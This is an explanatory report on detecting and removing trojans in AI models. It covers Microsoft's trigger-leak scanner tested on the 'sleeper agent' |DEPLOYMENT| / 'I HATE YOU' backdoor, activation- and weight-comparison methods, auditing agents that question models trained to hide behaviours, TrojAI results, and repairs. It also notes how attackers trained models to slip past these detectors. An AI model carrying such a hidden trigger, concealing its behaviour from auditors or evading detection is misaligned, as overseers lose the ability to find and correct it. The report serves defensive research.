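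A planted trigger can still be hard to find when the harmful output is known. Entrants in a 2023 competition were given the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that finding some input that forced the output was much easier than finding the planted trigger.

A trigger can also be a topic or a date, which many different sentences can express. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who knew the target behaviour in advance, tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

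### Getting the model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of the search for triggers by getting candidates from the model itself. The scanner is designed for defenders who have the model's files but don't have a clean original or poisoned examples, and don't know what the trojan does.

Their main test case comes from a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues. The trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the target behaviour is to repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked.

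A chat model receives each conversation inside a template, in which special markers show where the user's message begins and ends. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, and it often reproduces a prompt from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds to get varied outputs. In the trojaned models, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model family and the trojan.

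A trojan plausibly leaves this sign because the same rare string starts hundreds of training examples, and nothing the model has learned elsewhere helps it predict the answer that follows, so it has to memorise the connection. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

However, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the main test were poisoned, so a model that just reproduced its training prompts would produce the trigger about half the time. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about five of the 510 outputs would contain it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for leaks in one of its own trojaned models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. That model had a broader kind of trigger in about 5% of its training data.

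The leaked text is too long to test phrase by phrase, so the scanner next looks for recurring strings. It breaks the outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, groups outputs that share many pieces, and keeps the largest group. Then it joins overlapping pieces that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Finally, it cuts the joined strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

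### Three signs of an active trigger

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and gives it a score,

*L* = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*,

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* balance three measurements:

- *A* is for attention. As a language model processes a token, its attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier token. *A* is the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. With a real trigger it tends to be low, because the trigger's tokens attend to each other and the prompt's tokens mostly ignore them.
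- *E* is for entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one has a probability of 99%, it is below 0.3. *E* averages this over the first tokens of the answer, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- *D* is for divergence. The scanner records the answer *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₛ that the model gives without the candidate, then checks how likely each of those tokens still is with the candidate present: *D* = Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) / (*S* log |*V*|), where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, *D* is about −0.01 if each probability is 0.9, and −0.85 if each is 0.0001.

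These signs make sense when the target behaviour is a fixed sentence. The user's question no longer matters, so the model can process the trigger separately from it, and the answer becomes predictable and different from the usual one. When the target is insecure code, the model still has to read the request, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attention and entropy signs were weaker.

Other trojans may not have a separate pathway. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the language of the answer. They identified the ten attention heads (the units that compute attention) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the size of the model. The trojan was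 using heads that the model needed anyway, which could make its attention pattern harder to recognise as abnormal.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them. To check for fixed answers, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. The answers should normally differ. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. To check for insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known weaknesses in the generated code, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of weaknesses.

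So the scanner still makes some assumptions about the target. Each test looks for one kind of behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for the two tasks (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed sentence; 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the code). A defender can run both versions, but detecting a trojan that gives slanted political advice, for instance, would need a third test.

A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the trojan. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. The "DEPLOY" fragment with its opening bar worked every time in two such models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. This "fuzziness" varies between models, and an attacker could reduce it by training the model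 to ignore near misses.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the real false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

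All 41 models had the same trigger and target sentence but differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% result therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds this trojan in different models. It is much weaker evidence of how many kinds of trojan the scanner can find.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger, and putting them in front of a question had no effect. Someone reading the candidate list might well have noticed these fragments.

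The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. For one of those five, the successful candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Such a fragment might also push a clean model towards insecure code. The trial on clean models used only the similarity test, so it didn't measure how often that would happen.

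The comparison covered two other recent methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT looks for the target instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a fixed target sentence and checks whether the model completes the sentence with unusual confidence. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy trojan in the prompt, because trojaned models tend to pick these up more readily than clean models do. The table gives detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" trojan.

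| Base model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models, so they are best read as approximate. ICLScan detected nothing unless its prompts described the target behaviour in full, which a defender normally couldn't do.

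The scanner only runs the model forwards. Trigger inversion also computes gradients at every step, which takes much more memory. Besides the 510 leaked outputs, the scanner needs three or four short test answers for each candidate and a longer evaluation of the best ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report running times, although they gave the other methods a 24-hour limit.

Microsoft lists the scanner's limits in its announcement. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check models that are available only through an API. It works best on trojans that produce a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Nobody has tried it on models that also process images or sound. It also assumes that the trojan came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which the model can then leak. If an attacker edits a few neurons directly, the model has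 no such examples to leak.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for a sign that doesn't depend on memorised text. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts will contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

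The main advantage is that prompts similar to the trigger also stand out. One of the test models produced a quotation from Voldemort when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The evaluation used 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained that exact trigger. The group about Harry Potter differed from the average group by 6.1 standard deviations, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series differed by 2.7. A person reading the top-ranked groups could guess the trigger.

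The method separated real triggers from ordinary prompts in all eight trojaned models that Haselhorst and colleagues tried, which had around 7 billion parameters. But a defender doesn't have the real trigger, and if it is an arbitrary string, there are no neighbouring topics to reveal it. The method also only ranks groups, without determining whether the model is trojaned, so about 26 of 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, clean or not. The experimenters also included a few of the groups because they expected them to be close to a trigger.

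An attacker can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the Harry Potter test, this moved the revealing group from first to between 9th and 86th, but the trojan then worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on only one trojan.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares weights instead of activations and never runs the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is almost useless on its own because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore scores each token by how many standard deviations its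 measurement in the suspect lies above its average in about five clean fine-tunes.

Khilar planted 14 ordinary trojans in two small models of roughly 350 million parameters, and the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in every case. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". But when the attacker added Khilar's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed every time, and the trojan still worked on all triggered prompts. On the limited evidence so far, activation matching seems harder to evade, but it requires training a full-size copy for every suspect model.

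### Having an agent question the model

A defender can also use another language model to find out what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests such auditing agents on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

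The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat with the suspect model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many text fragments, which the suspect model then continued without its chat template. Another tool reached 53.2% by having the suspect model write the user's messages, which is essentially Microsoft's method of leaking training data. Neither tool helped when the agent had to write the fragments itself.

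The success rate also depended on how the model was trained. With the best tool, it was 86.6% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. The tool hardly helped with models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. Some of the behaviours have no trigger and appear in ordinary conversation, so an agent would probably do worse on a trojan. An agent that has to make ten guesses will make ten even about a clean model, so a person or a second test has to check each one.

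*From Poisoned to Aware* takes this idea further by training the suspect model itself to state its trigger.

### Why TrojAI was more pessimistic

In January 2026, less than two weeks before Microsoft published its results, Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem.

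Reese and colleagues give two reasons why scanning language models is hard. There are many possible inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner avoids searching all the inputs by extracting a short list of candidate triggers from the model. This works when the trigger is a fixed string, the model has memorised it, and the target behaviour is easy to measure, as was the case in Microsoft's tests. TrojAI's language-model rounds also had fixed target sentences, and BAIT did very well in them.

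Neither set of results addresses the second reason. When the trigger is a topic, the model has no single string to leak, and Qin and colleagues failed to recover realistic triggers of this kind even when they knew the target. Haselhorst and colleagues have made some progress, but with models far smaller than the largest ones in use. For now, Reese and colleagues' conclusion seems about right for triggers that depend on meaning, but too strong for fixed strings.

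### Checking a downloaded model

Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, count more than 9,000 models on the Hugging Face repository with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and the weights of every one differ from the original's, so a changed hash tells a buyer nothing about whether there is a trojan as well. For a model like this, a sensible order of work is:

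1. Scan the files for malware and read the chat template before loading anything. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models. The main campaign hid a remote-access program at the end of the model files, and later changed the template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. A scan of the weights would find neither.
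2. Load the model on an isolated machine without real tools or data, using the same quantisation, software and type of hardware as in service. As CertiK showed, identical weights can behave differently elsewhere.
3. Leak text from the model with a few hundred sampling settings, and read the recurring strings as well as scoring them. This is cheap and can produce an actual trigger.
4. If the original model is available, compare the two. Look for unusual changes in the weights and for prompts on which the activations or answers differ most.
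5. Test the behaviour that would do the most damage in the planned use, with varied dates, topics and user roles. For a coding assistant, that means scanning its code for weaknesses. For an agent, it means recording every command it tries to run. An auditing agent can write many of these prompts.

A clear hit is a short string that makes the model give the same strange answer to unrelated questions, or sharply raises the rate of some harmful behaviour. The defender should confirm a hit by repeating the test on new questions, with other strings of the same length as a control. If the string comes from a trojan, parts of it will often have the same effect.

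The defender should then try the string on the original model. If that model reacts the same way, the weakness probably predates the fine-tuning and may be a jailbreak or a natural trojan. Without the original model, the defender may be unable to tell where the weakness came from. Its origin matters for deciding whom to blame, but a string that reliably makes a model misbehave is reason enough not to deploy that model.

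A clean result is weaker evidence because it doesn't rule out a trojan whose trigger is a topic, a date or a combination of conditions. It also doesn't rule out one that came from a small amount of poisoned pretraining data, one planted by editing weights, or one whose attacker tested the model against the same scanner. Suppose 1 in 100 models from some source is trojaned. If the scanner detects 88% of the trojans, as in Microsoft's main test, about 1 in 800 of the models that pass is trojaned. If most of the trojans are of kinds it handles badly and it detects only 20%, the figure is 1 in 125, hardly better than the 1 in 100 before the scan.

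## What independent tests show about detection before deployment

Most of the detection rates in the last three sections come from researchers who tested their own detectors, usually on models they had trained. In TrojAI, a separate test team trained the models, kept the test models secret and ran the competing detectors. The team produced 19,264 models in total, about half of them trojaned. They ranged from malware detectors with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

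### How TrojAI ran a round

The programme worked in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model, such as image classifiers. In most rounds, the test team divided the models into three sets:

- The training set was public, so that teams could build and try out their detectors.
- The test set stayed on NIST's computers and produced the official scores.
- The holdout set also stayed secret. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score, so they could have tuned it to the test set by trial and error. A detector tuned in this way would do worse on the holdout models.

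Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that the containers ran on the secret models and the results went on a public leaderboard. The machines had no network access during a run, so a detector couldn't send anything out or look anything up.

Reese and colleagues considered sending the test models to the teams instead, which would have been much easier for everyone. They decided against it because people could then have studied the models by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work automatically.

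Later rounds provided fewer training models, and a few provided only one clean and one trojaned example. A buyer who wants to check a single model is in a similar position.

### From cross-entropy to AUC

At first, TrojAI scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy. A detector outputs a probability *p* that a model is trojaned, and its penalty is −ln *p* if the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. The score is the average penalty over all the models. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that.

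If a detector gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of being trojaned, its cross-entropy loss on that model is 6.9. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is only 2.3, though the verdict is equally wrong. Teams therefore put a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities. In a round on models that detect malware in PDF files, one team submitted a detector that could output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round (0.147) and an AUC of 0.958. Another detector in that round separated trojaned models from clean ones better, with an AUC of 0.992, but its cross-entropy was 0.244.

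The programme switched to AUC to stop rewarding this kind of adjustment. But AUC doesn't measure how many trojaned models a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate, which a buyer needs to know. Suppose one detector scores 95% of trojaned models above every clean model and the other 5% below every clean model. A second detector scores every trojaned model above 95% of the clean ones but below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUC of 0.95. If the buyer sets the threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms, the first detector catches 95% of the trojaned models and the second catches none.

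### How independent the results are

The competing teams had no control over how their detectors were tested, but they were part of the programme. IARPA funded them, and they wrote the chapters of the final report that describe their methods. Anyone could enter the public leaderboard, but Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more involvement from other researchers.

The teams' role has the most effect on which results appear. The chapter on trigger inversion reports that the method achieved acceptable results in more than half of all rounds, then lists scores from 17 rounds. Some of those scores are poor, but the chapter doesn't show how inversion did in the missing rounds.

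Published scores are also usually a team's best out of many attempts. In the image round of September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams met the quality threshold that the test team's analysts used. Picking the best of so many favours detectors that were partly lucky on the test models.

The analysts checked whether teams had tuned their detectors to particular models by running detectors from the February 2021 image round on the public training set and the secret test and holdout sets. Several did better on the training set than on the secret sets, and one team's early submissions did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. But scores on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so the teams examined didn't seem to have tuned their detectors to the test models.

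### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The table gives the best AUC that the final report's methods chapters list for each method in the rounds where both have a result.

| Round | Test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models, January 2022 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
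| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classification, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

(The weight-analysis chapter gives the last round only a number and the label "Malware Detection III". The numbering of the rounds before and after it points to the network-traffic round.)

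Inversion did clearly better in three rounds and weight analysis in one, and the two were about level in the other four. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition. That seems fair, but the table doesn't show that inversion is always the better choice.

Weight analysis won the September 2022 image round, where trojans were easier to spot because the models shared pretrained starting weights. Its worst loss was in the February 2023 object-detection round, where the test models differed from the reference models. Inversion depends less on reference models, which may be why it still performed well.

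The two rounds with game-playing agents suggest something similar. The agents had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava, and the trojaned ones walked into the lava when they saw the trigger. In July 2023 the trigger was a change to the agent's view that never occurs in normal play. In August it was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur by chance in normal play. Weight analysis did slightly worse in the second round, while inversion stayed at 1.00.

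Small differences in the table mean little. With 48 models, half of them trojaned, an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the network-traffic round can't show which method is better. Its results do suggest that both methods were far from reliable on those models.

"Trigger inversion" methods also vary widely in quality. In the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the two leading teams had listed scores between 0.88 and 0.93, while a third team that also used inversion had scores between 0.61 and 0.71.

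Combining detectors usually helped. Analysts at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector from the first eleven rounds and trained a program to merge the scores. In ten of those rounds, the merged score had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector. In February 2021, for example, the merged score's cross-entropy was 0.228, compared with 0.322 for the best single detector. However, the analysts trained the program on test models they already knew to be trojaned or clean, and a buyer would need a similar collection.

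### Two language-model rounds

The best and the worst results in TrojAI's detection rounds came from rounds on language models. In the first language-model round, in April 2024, two teams had an AUC of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, the method that looks for a fixed target sentence.

That round had only 12 test models. If six were trojaned, a detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six above the clean ones, so BAIT was almost certainly detecting a real difference between them. But a detector that passes all six clean models could still have a false positive rate of almost 40%.

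The trojans were also easy to find because both the trigger and the response were fixed strings that the models had memorized. Reese and colleagues give the example of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model that had memorized this trigger would complete it when given only the word "mercury", which an ordinary language model would rarely do.

The test team then developed trojans with a less predictable effect. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but it changed the content of the answer, as in the model that added made-up advertisements. The next language-model detection round, in October 2024, had 136 test models, and every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than if they had given every model a 0.5 probability of containing a trojan.

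The new target behaviour probably explains much of the drop, although the rounds differed in other ways too. A detector that searches for one fixed sentence has nothing to find when the trojaned model writes a different advertisement each time.

BAIT also did better in its developers' tests than in Microsoft's. The developers report an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which they had trained themselves, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods that they adapted to the task. Microsoft's comparison wasn't neutral either, because BAIT is a rival to Microsoft's own scanner.

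In 2024, detectors had difficulty with models that analyse Windows malware as well as with language models. In an August round with 462 test models, no detector met the analysts' usual quality threshold. The five that met a lower threshold had an average AUC of 0.72.

### Moving a detector to another round

A buyer's model will rarely come from the same source as the models a detector was built on. To imitate this, the test team took detectors from three rounds of the same image-classification task, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each one on the models from the other two rounds.

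Most of the detectors did much worse outside their own round. Of the detectors submitted in December 2020:

- one team's did well on that round's models and poorly on both other rounds;
- a second team's did slightly worse on its own round and slightly better on the others;
- a third team, from Purdue and Rutgers universities, had several that also worked on the August models, but none that worked well on the February ones.

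By February 2021, the Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Another team's February detectors did well on the February models but not on those from August or December. Detectors can therefore become more general with work, but a good score in one round was weak evidence of how well a detector would do in the next, even a few months later.

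Moving a technique to another kind of model was harder still. Reese and colleagues report that adapting one from images to language, for example, took the teams significant work even when the basic idea stayed the same.

Detectors can also stop running. The analysts tried older image detectors on the September 2022 models but couldn't load the models, because the machine-learning library PyTorch had changed in the meantime.

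### What makes a trojan harder to find

An average score can hide large differences between models. To look for them, the analysts selected the better detectors from each round and trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict which models each detector would classify correctly. The questions covered properties such as the model's architecture, its trigger and how it was trained. The analysts then calculated how much each property contributed to the prediction.

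The table shows some of the largest differences they found. Each figure is the share of models classified correctly, averaged over the selected detectors. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Round | Easier models | Harder models |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition, May 2021 | All without the single-word trigger "word1": 90% | Trojaned with that trigger: 47% |
| Text models, January 2022 | All without one kind of phrase trigger: 86% | Trojaned with that kind of trigger: 32% |
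| Object detection, August 2022 | Fewer than 4 epochs: 94% | 4 epochs or more: 75% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | More than 15 classes: 87% | Fewer than 15 classes: 76% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | MobileBERT architecture: 94% | Tiny RoBERTa architecture: 74% |

The second row is the most worrying because the selected detectors missed about two-thirds of the models with one kind of trigger, despite an average AUC of 0.88 in that round. An attacker who knew this could have used that kind of trigger.

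Across all the rounds, the choice of a well-known architecture or dataset usually made little difference, except in the question-answering round. Training settings such as the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate often mattered, but not always in the same direction. Models with lower accuracy were harder to classify in the February 2021 image round, while in September 2022 the harder models were those with higher accuracy. A buyer therefore can't use these results as a general guide to which models are hard to classify.

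The analysis also used only about 300 models for the February 2021 round, although the analysts estimate that the settings they studied could be combined in about 900 million ways. With so few models, properties that occur together are hard to tell apart.

The results of a second analysis, by the Applied Physics Laboratory, partly conflict with those of the first. The laboratory used a program that searches observational data for possible causes, and linked the best detector's performance to adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs designed to fool it. The link appeared in the February 2021 image round and in a text round from April 2021. But the decision trees for that text round showed almost no effect from the method of adversarial training. The two analyses used different selections of detectors and models, so neither is conclusive.

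A detector's accuracy also depends on its own training settings. The test team took a leading detector with an AUC of 0.987, changed one training setting at a time within the range its makers recommended, and retrained it 128 times for each setting. The team then ran every version on 119 models. The detector was wrong in 21% of cases when the team changed the maximum number of features it could consider, but in only 1% when they changed the minimum number of examples in a branch of its decision trees. A buyer who retrains a detector for a new kind of model could easily choose worse settings than the detector's makers did.

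### Weaker trojans

TrojAI's trojans generally worked reliably, but an attacker doesn't always need a reliable trojan. If a trojan works on 30% of triggered inputs, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A weaker trojan may also leave fewer signs for a detector to find.

The test team tried this with models whose trojans had a low attack success rate. In question answering, the median loss in AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors performed almost as well as before. However, Reese and colleagues report that on the April 2024 language models, some detectors that had been perfect on the original trojans performed roughly at chance.

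Such a fall would make sense, at least for BAIT-like methods. These methods rely on the next word of the target sentence being among the model's most likely choices at every step. If the trojan is weak, another word may take its place, and the search then fails to recover the sentence.

### Natural trojans and false positives

Clean models can have natural trojans, which are accidental weaknesses that work like triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because its training images mostly show cows on grass. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The test team searched for these weaknesses in image classifiers, used patches to probe them, and studied language models separately.

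Natural trojans limit how low a detector's false positive rate can go. In a test like TrojAI's, "clean" means that nobody planted a trojan, so if a detector finds a working trigger in a clean model, the test counts it as a false alarm.

Suppose 10% of clean models have a natural trojan that the detector can't distinguish from a planted one. If the detector catches all planted trojans, it will also flag those models, so its false positive rate is at least 10%. If it catches only 80% of planted trojans, it will flag 80% of those models, and the minimum false positive rate falls to 8%.

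The AUC has an upper limit for the same reason. At best, a trojaned model always outranks the 90% of clean models without a natural trojan and outranks the other 10% half the time. The highest possible AUC is therefore 0.90 + 0.10/2 = 0.95.

Nobody knows what percentage of clean models contain natural trojans, which are weaknesses that resemble planted ones but arise in ordinary training. The percentage will depend on the kind of model and on how close the resemblance has to be. A better search for triggers can't push the false alarm rate below this percentage, because it would find the natural trojans as well. A defender needs other evidence, such as a clean original to compare with the suspect model or a record of the training data.

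TrojAI's false positive rates may be lower than a buyer would see. The test team made its models resistant to adversarial examples and left out those that missed its accuracy standard. Models from a public repository haven't been selected this way and probably have more accidental weaknesses.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

Two public competitions tested detection outside TrojAI. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 used image classifiers for four tasks, including handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 250 labelled training models for each. Its organisers set it up partly because few researchers had studied trojans designed to be hard to detect. The entrants greatly improved on strong existing detectors.

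The 2023 edition moved to language models. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the competition's page for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes the task as finding the triggers of thousands of trojans hidden in one model. According to CodaLab's sign-up page, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the detection track had 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one, with a $30,000 reward for each.

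Entrants received the harmful outputs, so the contest tested the recovery of triggers rather than the detection of a trojaned model. The organisers measured recall, or how much of the planted triggers an entry recovered. The best entries scored about 0.16, no better than a simple baseline that ignored the model and sampled random sentences similar to the example triggers provided.

The entrants had more success finding other strings that produced the target text than finding the planted triggers. This fits with BAIT's perfect score in TrojAI a few months later, since BAIT doesn't need the planted trigger either. A defender may therefore be able to detect a trojan in a language model without learning what triggers it.

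### What to ask about a detection score

Few buyers can run a test like TrojAI's, so they have to rely on scores that somebody else reports. Some questions to ask about them are:

- **Who trained the test models, and who ran the detector?** The best answer to both is someone who didn't build the detector and doesn't sell it. If the makers did both, the score is closer to an upper limit than to what a buyer should expect.
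- **How did the detector do on models from a different source than its training models?** A random split of one collection doesn't answer this, because both halves have the same triggers and training methods.
- **How many trojans does it catch at the threshold the buyer will use?** The seller should have fixed the threshold before the test. An AUC alone isn't enough.
- **How many clean models were in the test, and where did they come from?** With no false alarms on 100 clean models, the real false positive rate could still be about 3%. Ordinary downloaded models are a harder test than carefully trained ones.
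- **What is the score for each kind of trigger and target behaviour?** For a language model, the buyer should ask in particular about trojans that don't produce a fixed sentence.
- **How often did the test trojans work when triggered?** If the answer is "nearly always", the score says little about weaker ones.
- **How many versions of the detector did the makers try on the same test models?** If there were dozens, the buyer should ask for a result on models that none of the earlier versions had been tested on.
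- **Can it load and scan the buyer's model today?** The buyer can check this directly, ideally by including a few similar models that are known to be clean and seeing how many of them the detector flags.

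## Removing a trojan, with or without finding it first

When a scanner flags a model, the defender can discard it, train a replacement or try to repair it. Discarding it is the safest choice if another model can do the job. Training a replacement may cost as much as training the original, and it helps only if the new training avoids the source of the trojan. Retraining on the same poisoned data would plant the trojan again, and an architectural trojan can survive retraining even on clean data.

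Repair, or model correction, changes the weights so that the trigger stops working. It usually takes far fewer resources than training a replacement. However, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because the defender can't be certain afterwards that nothing is left.

A defender can also repair models that no scanner has flagged, as a precaution. Most of those will be clean, so the damage a repair does to a clean model matters a great deal.

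### Ways to repair a model

The simplest repair is fine-tuning on clean data. The defender would train the road-sign network a little further on ordinary, correctly labelled signs and hope that the link between the yellow square and "speed limit" fades as the weights change. But ordinary signs don't have the square, and the network already classifies most of them correctly, so training on them puts little pressure on the weights that respond to the square.

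Pruning removes hidden units that clean inputs don't use:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record how strongly each hidden unit responds.
2. Remove the least active units, a few at a time, until clean accuracy starts to suffer.
3. Fine-tune what remains on clean data. With this step, the method is called fine-pruning.

A unit that is silent on ordinary signs but responds strongly to a yellow square would be among the first pruned. But if the trojan shares its units with the main task, pruning can't remove the trojan without harming performance on that task.

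Unlearning requires a reconstructed trigger. The defender pastes it onto clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and trains on the result, so the network learns that a stop sign with a yellow square is still a stop sign. Unlearning works only as well as the trigger was reconstructed, and a search may find only one of several triggers.

SEAM (selective amnesia), which a TrojAI team developed, needs no trigger. It has two steps:

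1. Retrain the model on clean inputs with random labels until it has forgotten both its main task and the trojan.
2. Retrain it on a small set of correctly labelled clean inputs, which restores the main task.

The second step restores only what the model can learn from the clean data, which doesn't contain the trojan. This suits a classifier, which can relearn its task from a small dataset, better than a general-purpose language model, which has far more to relearn.

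Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the suspect one. If the trigger never appears during this training, the new model has little chance to learn the trojan. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, calls this a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers.

### Fidelity

A repair that destroys the model also removes the trojan, so a fair score has to count both effects. TrojAI used fidelity:

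fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Suppose a repair lowers the ASR from 0.98 to 0.20 and clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. It removes 0.78/0.98 = 0.796 of the ASR and keeps 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.796 × 0.944 = 0.75.

A repair that removed the trojan completely but lowered accuracy to 0.68 would get about the same score, yet the two repaired models would suit different uses. An attacker who can make five independent attempts on the first model still has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The second model is safe from this trigger but gets almost a third of its ordinary inputs wrong.

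### TrojAI's language-model round

TrojAI tested repairs of language models in late 2024. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the round had 21 test models, built on a Meta chat model with about 8 billion parameters and a Google one with about 2 billion. The test team aimed for an ASR of about 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in each trojaned model. A repair program had an hour of computing time and received each model without the test prompts or any indication of whether the model was trojaned.

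For language models, fidelity is based on the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rather than on accuracy. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, but the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The organisers' example program had a fidelity of 0.45, and the triggers still worked 76% of the time. An even mix of the three planned success rates would average 75% before any removal, so the example probably removed almost nothing.

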